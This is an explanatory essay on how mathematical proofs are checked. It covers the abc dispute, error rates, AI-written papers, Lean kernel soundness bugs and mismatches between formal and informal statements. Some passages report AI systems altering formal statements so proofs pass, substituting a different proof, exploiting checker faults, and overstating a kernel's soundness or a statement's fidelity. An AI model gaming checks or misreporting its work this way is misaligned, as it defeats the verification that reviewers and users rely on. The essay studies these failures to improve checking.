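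Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It filled four papers, more than 500 pages in total, and depended on a new theory he had developed largely alone. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing it with him, and then published an objection to one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements made on different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that once all the comparisons are consistent with one another, the inequality that was supposed to imply the conjecture becomes vacuous.

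Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had oversimplified the theory by treating the copies as the same, and so had refuted an argument he never made. He argued that the copies have to stay distinct. Scholze and Stix answered that keeping them distinct would not fix the step. A journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists still consider the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and that hardly any expert now wants to discuss it.

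Corollary 3.12 is a single step in Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but judging it requires learning hundreds of pages of new definitions, and few people have done so. Adding referees helps little if they must first accept one side's account of what the terms mean. A proof assistant such as Lean would force both sides to write out the disputed comparisons. Mochizuki said in 2025 that he wanted to see the theory formalized in Lean. Nobody seems to have finished a formal proof, since one would have settled the matter and abc is still considered open.

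### How often published proofs are wrong

These four cases are famous, and famous proofs attract unusually careful readers. In the collection by Bayer and colleagues, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors, meaning incorrect proofs or theorems. The evidence for this is weak. When he gave the same figure in his 1995 essay "How to Write a Proof", he described its basis as anecdotal.

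A study from October 2026 has better data on a slightly different question. Researchers at the MathArena project asked an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work before refereeing, and to look for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives the results:

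| | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Clear intention, but the literal wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

In the larger group, 36% of papers had a major or minor error, close to Lamport's third, though five out of six of those errors were simple to repair. The study probably understates the number of flawed proofs, because a counterexample can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one. But refereeing might have removed some of the errors before publication.

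The 1.5% for the newer papers represents two papers, whereas the earlier rate would have given about eight. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks that many authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before posting. He also suggests that the checker may be missing errors, because more of the recent papers are partly AI-written and models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments. The checker and the AI that helped write the paper would then miss some of the same errors, as human readers with the same training do.

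### Which errors can be repaired

Many mathematicians are relaxed about these error rates because they expect most errors to be repairable. They rarely believe an important theorem only because of its proof. They also believe it because it agrees with examples, resembles other theorems, and has consequences that turn out to be true. If a step in the proof fails, this other evidence remains and makes a repair likely.

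Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, recalled in a 2014 essay that several groups had studied one of his papers from the early 1990s in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing anything wrong. He discovered a mistake in the proof of a key lemma only when he lectured on the material in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but he found a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected version in 2006.

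In a more worrying case that Voevodsky also described, Carlos Simpson posted an argument in 1998 that the main result of an older paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, and they had already considered and dismissed a similar objection. Voevodsky kept believing the result until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from an author they trust and looks like other arguments they know to be correct. This led him to work on proof assistants.

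Some errors do spread to later papers. In a 1970 paper, Noel Baker claimed to prove that a function that is defined and smooth on the whole complex plane, but is not a polynomial, has at most one completely invariant domain. This is a region that the function maps onto itself and into which it sends no point from outside. About fifty years later Lasse Rempe-Gillen noticed that a key step in the proof was false. The simple function e<sup>z</sup> + z is a counterexample. Bayer and colleagues report that Rempe-Gillen could use other methods to repair some of the main results that had relied on Baker's paper. Other results, some of them 35 years old, became open questions again, as did Baker's own theorem. Several authors had also generalized the faulty method and so repeated the mistake in new theorems.

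Reuse makes an error harmless only if some of the mathematicians who use the result have independent reasons to believe it. A theorem with several proofs and many tested consequences is robust in this sense. Even a long chain of papers is fragile if they all use one technique. Citation counts don't distinguish between these cases.

### More papers, the same referees

AI systems have made papers much easier to write, but not to referee. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports that the monthly number of mathematics papers on arXiv rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) found that monthly numbers have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. If a referee spends 30 hours on each paper, the extra 2,267 papers in August would occupy about 425 people full time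 for a month. Many of these papers will never reach a journal, but many that do will need more than one referee.

Craven points out that the supply of referees may even shrink. Editors look for referees among people who have published in a field, and they avoid authors they suspect of mass-producing papers with AI. The remaining experts then receive more requests and refuse more of them. Refereeing also depends on reciprocity, and an AI system that writes papers does not review other papers in return. Harlev doubts that the quality of the new papers matters much, because either way there are too many for the present system.

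The increase affects other fields as well. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Since October 1, each author may submit only two papers a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators spend time on them too (The Insider, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Under a separate rule, authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

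Hundreds of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which warns that AI models write unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Sixteen researchers drafted it after a conference in September 2025. They say these arguments put growing pressure on reviewers, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. A referee who used to reject a careless paper after two pages may now have to read twenty to find the mistake.

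On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory, and considered seven relevant, but only one had a formal proof.

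Some of the papers were also hard to read. One mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had been editing a journal, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). An editor can normally reject such a paper and wait for a better one, but that is less attractive when the paper may correctly solve a problem people have worked on for decades.

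About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematics papers came with a Lean proof, so mathematicians don't need to check those proofs step by step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the 58% of results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs.

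## Handing the steps to a small proof-checking program

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, a referee can leave checking the individual steps to Lean's kernel. The kernel checks every step to the same standard, whoever wrote the proof. But like any program, the kernel can have faults, so the referee still has to decide whether to trust it.

### From text to verdict

Consider the theorem that "A and B" implies "B and A". An author could prove it in Lean like this:

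```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. A and B are propositions, h is a proof of "A and B", and the goal is "B and A". The other lines are tactics, which are instructions for building the proof. The first tactic splits the goal into two smaller goals, B and A. The next two prove B with the right half of h and A with the left half.

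The kernel never receives these instructions. A larger part of Lean, the elaborator, carries them out, fills in details that the author omitted and produces a proof object, a single expression made of elementary rules. Apart from some punctuation, it looks like this:

```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : And A B) =>
  And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)
```

In Lean, a rule of logic works like a function that takes proofs and returns a proof. The kernel works through the expression from the inside out:

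1. h is a proof of "A and B", by assumption.
2. And.right takes a proof of "A and B" and returns a proof of B. Here it takes h, so the result proves B.
3. And.left returns a proof of A in the same way.
4. And.intro B A takes a proof of B and a proof of A, in that order, and returns a proof of "B and A".
5. The result matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had mixed up left and right, And.intro would have received a proof of A where it needs a proof of B, and the kernel would have rejected the object. Normally the elaborator would catch the mistake first and show an error, but the kernel's check doesn't depend on that. Tactics, search programs and AI models don't have to be reliable, because the kernel still checks everything they produce.

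Checking real theorems takes more work. "2 + 2" and "4" are different strings of symbols, so the kernel must calculate to confirm that they are equal. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists this among the kernel's core tasks, along with handling inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel derives the matching rule of induction from this definition. The kernel also has optional shortcuts for calculating with numerals and text.

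Proof objects are much longer than what the author writes. In the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena*, opened by Breitner (2026), James Hanson gave the example of a lemma that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1. Its proof takes two short lines in Lean, but a file containing the proof object and everything it refers to has 572 lines. Computers can check far larger files. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests programs for checking Lean proofs, has a 5.9-gigabyte file containing Mathlib. In late November 2026, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check it, and the fastest alternative took 63 seconds.

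### Two designs

A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small independent program can check its proofs. Lean and Rocq satisfy it because they store the proof object, so a sceptic can write a separate checking program and run it on the same proof. The sceptic then has to trust only that program and the logic itself.

Storing every step of a proof takes a lot of memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that this was already a problem in 1972 for Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF, which ran on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to discard each step after carrying it out and keep only the resulting theorems in memory.

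Forgetting the steps is safe only if nothing else can pass for a theorem. Milner therefore made "theorem" a protected type of data, which only the kernel's own functions can create. Each of these functions corresponds to an axiom or a rule of inference. HOL Light, a modern system of this kind, can prove the small theorem with four calls:

| Function | Theorem it returns |
|---|---|
| ASSUME, applied to "A and B" | From "A and B", infer "A and B" |
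| CONJUNCT2, applied to the first theorem | From "A and B", infer B |
| CONJUNCT1, applied to the first theorem | From "A and B", infer A |
| CONJ, applied to the second and third theorems | From "A and B", infer "B and A" |

A user can write any program around these functions, but no sequence of calls returns "0 = 1" unless the logic or the kernel is faulty. The LCF design has a drawback, which is that it gives a sceptic nothing to re-check. Paulson admits that the sceptic must trust both the kernel and the programming language that protects the theorems. Isabelle, which Paulson created, also uses the LCF design, but it can record proof objects on request.

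Paulson wants a script that people can read, in addition to either design. A mathematician who distrusts computers won't be reassured by a second checker, which is still "a great heap of computer code". This is a good argument for short proofs, but it helps little with a proof of millions of lines.

### What else has to work

The kernel is only one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a check to be worth believing.

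| Part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Kernel | It skips or misapplies a rule |
| Rules and axioms | They contradict each other, so every statement has a proof |
| Compiler and runtime | The running kernel behaves differently from its source code |
| Operating system and hardware | They corrupt the data or the result |
| Parser and display | People see a different statement from the one the kernel checked |

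Nearly all mathematics in Lean uses only three axioms beyond the built-in rules:

- **propext**: two propositions that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- **Quot.sound**: when an author groups objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group. For instance, if the relation is "has the same value", the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 become one number.
- **Classical.choice**: given a proof that a type has at least one member, an author may take a member without saying which.

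Together these axioms imply that every proposition is either true or false. A Lean user can print the list of axioms that any theorem depends on. For the small theorem above, the list is empty.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in Lean that the security company's researchers found using GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text, as its logical definition does, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean also lets an author settle a calculation in a proof by running compiled code. The researchers calculated the same piece both ways and so proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

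The fault was outside the kernel. Using compiled code to settle a calculation in a proof adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Lean therefore listed four axioms for Trail of Bits' proof instead of three. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous half of the fault, which affected memory safety, about three hours after the report, and the other half within five days.

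Another fault turned up in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program is running. In *who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent tested a compression program that its developers had proved correct. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in the runtime, and every version of Lean so far had it. Such a fault doesn't produce a false theorem by itself, but it means a program with a correct proof can still depend on a faulty runtime.

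### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The search was only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sound, because better tools may find bugs that earlier ones missed. Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the repair on July 22.

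The next case got much more attention. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in Rust.

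skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account of what had happened. Two unrelated faults were involved. The official kernel left out a check on one part of certain complicated inductive types. Nanoda made that check but failed to compare a name somewhere else. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where the official kernel never looked.

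Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. The developers had a repair ready an hour later and released it the same day. Nanoda's fault had been repaired by the week before, after a separate report by Jeremy Chen. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

The developers then reviewed the kernel again. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated August 10, 2026, list twelve changes to the kernel or closely related code. Five fix definite soundness problems, including Hulin's and the Collatz one, and the rest are mostly precautions.

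In 2022 Paulson discussed a contractor who delivers a verified operating system and secretly cheats on the proof. He thought that designing proof assistants to guard against such people seemed paranoid. That was reasonable when nearly all the people who wrote formal proofs were honest and faults did harm only by accident. An honest person would almost never stumble on two faults in the same expression, but an AI system that tries millions of variations to get a proof accepted can do so without anyone intending to cheat.

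### Checking an exported proof

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is reading it, in the same process as the kernel. A malicious program can therefore interfere with the kernel's memory or pass it definitions that the elaborator would have rejected. The first defence is to export the proof object to a plain text file, which contains no code for the computer to run, and check that file in a separate process.

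Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for this. It takes a trusted file with the theorem's statement, confirms that the submitted proof proves the same statement using only permitted axioms, and has the kernel check the export. Lean users had wanted something like it for a while. Rute (2025) argued that if such a tool ever passed a proof with the wrong statement or an extra axiom, people should be as shocked as they would be by a kernel bug.

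Exporting protected users of comparator from three of the five soundness problems repaired in August, including Hulin's. The other two, including the Collatz fault, still affected them. Exporting keeps a proof from tampering with the kernel, but the kernel can still check an expression incorrectly after reading it from a text file.

### Adding more checkers

A second kernel helps with that problem, because a false proof then has to pass both. According to Lean's notice of July 28, 2026, nanoda did not have the official kernel's fault, and users who updated it were safe. But the Collatz case also showed that a second kernel has limits.

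Suppose that each of two kernels has a fault somebody knows how to exploit, that this is true of each kernel 5% of the time, and that the faults are unrelated. Both kernels would be vulnerable at once 0.25% of the time, or about one day a year. This hardly matters for honest authors, but someone who wants to pass off a false proof can wait for that day, or look for people who haven't updated their software.

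The arena is meant to make faults in proof checkers easier to find. Developers submit their checkers, and the site tests whether they accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones. If two checkers disagree, at least one needs a closer look. Lean's developers say such disagreements expose bugs that neither checker would reveal alone.

The number of checkers grew from five in February 2026 to 36 in late November. Many are in Rust, but others are in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. Twenty-seven of the 36 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97 and accepted all 150 valid proofs.

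Passing the tests does not guarantee that a checker is sound. By February the official kernel, nanoda and a third checker, lean4lean, had each passed every test, though not all at the same time. By July all three were known to have soundness bugs. Tests catch faults someone has already thought of, and developers keep working on a checker until it passes. Joachim Breitner, who runs the arena, promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in his own small kernel, because each hole would mean that a test was missing.

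### When checkers fail together

Extra checkers add little if they make the same mistakes. Lean4lean was vulnerable to the Collatz fault because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code. Copying seems common enough that kiota's developer specifies in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* that it is "Not a nanoda fork".

Programs that share no code can still make the same errors, because their developers may all treat one program as the standard and copy its mistakes. Breitner explained in January that he had little to use as a specification except the official kernel, and in February he was still unsure whether a checker had to copy the kernel's odd behaviour in rare cases. The arena now puts such cases in a separate group of tests that have no right answer.

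Some parts of proof checking are also hard, and the programs' errors cluster there, as human referees' errors do. Nine of the arena's checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such errors in total. Spread evenly over 97 tests, that would be about 0.3 errors per test, but six of the nine checkers failed the same test. These six are written in five programming languages, although two pairs seem to be closely related.

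AI could make this worse. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that Claude Code wrote entirely by itself, in a new programming language designed for AI agents. The description calls the kernel "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but it accepted two invalid proofs, one of them in the test that five others also failed. If AI makes kernels easy to write, people will have many more of them, but ten kernels written by one model may all contain the same mistake.

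Adding more kernels won't catch some errors. Even a perfect checker will accept a proof if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means, or if the axioms contradict each other.

### Is too much in the kernel?

Paulson responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He argued that Lean's kernel does too much, but wrote that he was not gloating, since Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and someone might find a monstrous one tomorrow.

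Isabelle's most widely used logic, HOL, has no built-in rule for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler notions, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. If that code is wrong, the construction fails, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. In Lean, the kernel turns the type's definition into rules, so a mistake in that step can make the system unsound.

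One reply is that Lean's design makes proofs shorter and faster to check, because the kernel can calculate directly with numbers, lists and other inductive types. Logicians know how to reduce all of Lean's inductive types to a small fixed set, but every proof that used the others would then have to include the reduction. Defenders of Lean can also point out that its proofs come with proof objects that anyone can re-check, whereas a sceptic has to trust an LCF kernel, small as it may be. Lean's developers have promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

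The faults found so far mostly support Paulson's view. Two of the five soundness problems in the August release involved nested inductive types, where the new type appears inside another one, as in a tree whose branches are a list of trees. Judging by its name, the test that six checkers got wrong also concerns nested types. Adding more checkers helps little when many programmers get the same part of the kernel wrong, whereas moving that part out of the kernel would protect every checker at once.

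### Proving the checker correct

Tests can't cover every input, so the next step is to prove that a checker is correct. Researchers have done this for a large part of Rocq's logic. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* presents a checker that they wrote and verified in Rocq itself. In the process, they found that the official checker wrongly rejected some valid input, and its developers fixed the error.

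Mario Carneiro began a similar project for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the lean4lean checker and proves parts of the kernel correct, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. But the proofs did not cover the copied code for inductive types, which still had the Collatz fault in 2026. In the arena, lean4lean accepts no invalid proofs but rejects seven valid ones.

Two newer checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), each come with a proof that they are correct relative to set theory. Roughly, this means that if the set theory is consistent, the checker will never accept a proof of a contradiction. This guarantee also covers faults that nobody has thought to test for.

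| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Wrong answers | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 150 | 0 | 34 minutes |
| con-leche | 94 | 144 | 0 | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | 94 | 144 | 0 | 10 minutes |

Answers are missing where the two checkers declined a test because it uses a feature they don't support. Declining is safe, but it leaves the user without a verdict, in one case on an 863-megabyte library. Otherwise, the proofs of correctness seem to limit the checkers very little. Both checked all of Mathlib faster than the official kernel did.

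### Where the regress ends

Someone also has to check the proof that con-leche is correct. One of the arena's valid tests is a 669-megabyte file named after con-leche, which presumably contains the program and its proof. Con-leche accepts this file in about a minute and a half, but that is weak evidence, since a checker that accepted everything would accept it too. The acceptance of the same file by 26 other checkers is stronger evidence. They could still all be wrong, but a proof written in good faith would have to trigger a fault in every one of them by accident.

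The proof also covers only the program as its author wrote it. A compiler translates that program into machine code, and in 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a doctored compiler can plant a back door in the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The back door leaves no trace in anyone's source code. People can use several compilers, or prove a compiler correct, but they need another program to check that proof. No theorem can guarantee that a particular chip works as its designers intended, so the best anyone can do about the hardware is run the check on different machines.

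Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that Lean's whole logic is sound would therefore need an extra assumption. The proof that Rocq's verified checker is correct, for example, assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic terminates.

Logicians have proved on paper that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, are added. Set theorists consider this a modest assumption. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026) reports that nobody had formalized the soundness proof by January 2026. con-leche and con-ron now have correctness proofs that formally establish soundness for the parts of Lean they support, but these proofs still have to assume that the set theory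 is consistent. The reason to believe this is that mathematicians have used set theory heavily for more than a century and have found no contradiction since they settled on its present axioms.

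## Checking that the right statement was proved

Once a machine has accepted every step of a proof, people still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what they wanted to prove. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* lists three things that Lean's kernel doesn't check: whether a theorem is useful, whether anything satisfies its assumptions, and whether its definitions capture the intended meaning.

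A formal statement is usually short, but it uses names whose definitions may depend on other definitions. In one of OpenAI's Lean projects, the main theorem is written "theorem main : MainStatement", which does not show what was proved. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrace, a program that starts from a theorem's statement and collects every definition it depends on. It ignores proofs and stops when it reaches an outside library such as Mathlib. For 201 of OpenAI's main theorems, the median statement depended on 17 items written for the project, and the maximum was 1,041. The project containing "MainStatement" has 4,550 definitions and theorems in 417 files, but a reader needs only 24 of those definitions and theorems to understand what it proves.

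The definitions in Mathlib rest on further definitions. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin set out to write a Lean definition of a perfectoid space, a geometric object that Peter Scholze had introduced less than a decade earlier. Kevin Hartnett reported that they had to combine more than 3,000 definitions, with 30,000 connections between them. Reading all the definitions would take about twelve weeks of full-time work at ten minutes each. Hardly anyone does this, because most of them are standard definitions that many other people use.

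### Theorems that are true for an empty reason

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its assumptions. Here is a vacuous theorem in Lean, with a complete proof:

```
theorem strange (f : Nat → Nat) (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  have key : ∀ n, f n + n ≤ f 0 := by
    intro n
    induction n with
    | zero => simp
    | succ n ih => have := h n; omega
  have := key (f 0 + 1)
  omega
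```

The theorem is about a function f from the numbers 0, 1, 2, … to the same numbers. The assumption h is that each value of f is smaller than the one before. Since f falls by at least 1 at every step, f(n) + n never exceeds f(0), the fact called "key". But if n is f(0) + 1, then n alone exceeds f(0). Any statement follows from this contradiction, including 2 + 2 = 5.

The kernel correctly accepts this proof. The theorem is true of every function that satisfies h, but no such function exists, because a sequence of natural numbers that starts at 10 can fall at most ten times in a row. The same argument would also prove a more plausible conclusion, and then a reader might not notice the problem. Authors can rule out this problem by also proving that some example satisfies the assumptions.

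DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, recount that an early formal proof of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, used a definition of "prime" that accidentally excluded every number.

In other cases, only uninteresting examples satisfy the assumptions. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a repair to a theorem in a Lean library for statistics. We can think of it as being about a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. Given everything known before a round, the winnings from that round should average zero, and they should become known only afterwards. The faulty version required them to be known beforehand. The average of an amount that is already known is the amount itself, so the winnings had to be zero in every round, and the theorem covered only gamblers who never win or lose anything.

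### Unusual definitions and famous names

Some definitions differ from ordinary usage only in special cases. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values to expressions that mathematicians would call undefined. In Mathlib, 1/0 is 0, and so is any infinite sum that doesn't converge. The equation 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … = 0 is therefore a theorem. Experienced users know these conventions and check for convergence separately, but someone new to Lean could badly misread a theorem about a sum.

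A formal statement can also be much weaker than the famous problem it is named after. One Lean project contains formal versions of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists faults that people have found in the project's statements, most of them in September 2026.

| Problem | Fault in the formal version | Effect |
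|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | None of the geometric objects in question could have any points | The conjecture was vacuously true |
| P versus NP | Every yes-or-no problem counted as being in NP | P ≠ NP was easy to prove |
| Navier–Stokes | One version asked only for a proof that at least one of the official alternatives holds | It had a proof that used no fluid dynamics |
| Yang–Mills | The parts of the definition were not tied to Yang–Mills theory | A two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence part |

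The faulty statement of P ≠ NP was easy to prove because some problems are known not to be in P. The Hodge statement had a second fault, which would have made it false once someone repaired the first. The project's developers have fixed the P versus NP statement and removed the faulty Navier–Stokes version. They no longer accept proofs of the other two statements, which need rewriting.

### Comparing a proof with an agreed statement

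People can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. They put the theorem and its definitions in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks submitted proofs against it. An author can't pass the check by redefining "prime" or adding an assumption. Readers need to study only the trusted file, however long the proof is.

But comparator only compares one formal statement with another. If the trusted file had contained the faulty version of P versus NP, comparator would have accepted an easy proof of P ≠ NP. And many results have no trusted file, because the same person or AI system writes both the statement and the proof.

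*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives some idea of how often such statements are wrong. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 formal items with the 20 papers an AI system had translated them from. Lean had accepted all the proofs, but the experts found that 21 items, about one per paper, did not match their source. The system could revise a statement while looking for a proof, and an extra assumption often makes a theorem easier to prove.

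AI models can help with this review, but they are not yet reliable. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, together with the informal claims they were meant to express. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% of them correctly. Since 110 of the 197 were mismatches, a model that always answered "mismatch" would have scored 56%. Mismatches were much more common in this sample than in ordinary projects because the researchers had searched for suspicious cases. Another AI model wrote most of the reference answers, and a person decided only the uncertain ones, so the score partly measures how well two models agree.

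*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that audits the Lean code for gaps in the proof and separately uses a language model to judge whether the statement matches the paper.

### Why no proof can establish the match

DeDeo and Duede argue that people can gather evidence that a formal statement matches an informal one, but can never deduce it. A formal proof can show that two formal statements are equivalent, but the original claim is in ordinary mathematical language. Someone could translate the claim again and prove the two translations equivalent, but would then have to ask whether the second translation was right.

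I think this argument is correct, but the evidence can still be very strong. One way to test a definition is to prove facts that should follow from it. For "prime", we might prove that 2 is prime, that 4 is not, and that every number above 1 has a prime divisor. The definition that excluded every number would have failed the first of these tests. Sidharth Hariharan, who helped lead a project to formalize a theorem on sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that such tests usually catch mistakes, though some mistakes appear only when someone tries "something very bizarre or very deep".

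A second translation is useful evidence too, though it does not prove anything about the original claim. If two people translate a claim separately and their formal statements are equivalent, they have probably not both made a mistake, unless they share a misunderstanding. The prize-problem project includes a proof that its version of the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Mathlib's.

The best evidence that a standard definition is right is probably that many people have used it. If Mathlib's definition of "prime" were wrong, somebody would have failed to prove a well-known theorem about primes. There is little such evidence for the newest definitions. When Buzzard, Massot and Commelin finished defining perfectoid spaces, Lean users could do hardly anything with the definition, because Mathlib lacked the surrounding theory. Likewise, the 17 items behind a typical OpenAI theorem may have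 no other users, so readers must check them especially carefully.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. If this is right, no program can translate every possible text correctly. Particular theorems may still be easy to translate, just as it is easy to see that a simple loop stops after ten rounds.

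### When the formal proof is a different proof

Even if the statements match, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to turn the proof into a Lean proof, and it used the correct factorization instead. Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original proof was correct.

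The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which proves that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A bound involving pressure and the argument for it also differ. The Lean proof still reaches its conclusion, so the theorem is not in doubt, but the paper's stronger estimate has no formal proof.

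Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians reading the paper for its methods therefore can't assume that Lean has checked them, though this matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

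### Mismatches in OpenAI's 719 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release contains 719 manuscripts, after three were withdrawn early. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the 719 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. The 201 theorems that Shen and colleagues examined come from the release's 173 Lean projects.

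They describe one mismatch in detail. The manuscript claims that there is a two-dimensional shape, built from finitely many triangles, with an unusual combination of geometric properties. In the formal theorem, the shape has these properties but doesn't have to be two-dimensional. The definition of the shape includes a number n, which is the number of corners, but a hasty reader might take it for the dimension.

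OpenAI had disclosed this omission in its notes on the project. But when the researchers gave an AI reviewer the whole project, the reviewer concentrated on details of the proof and reported that the formal statement matched the claim.

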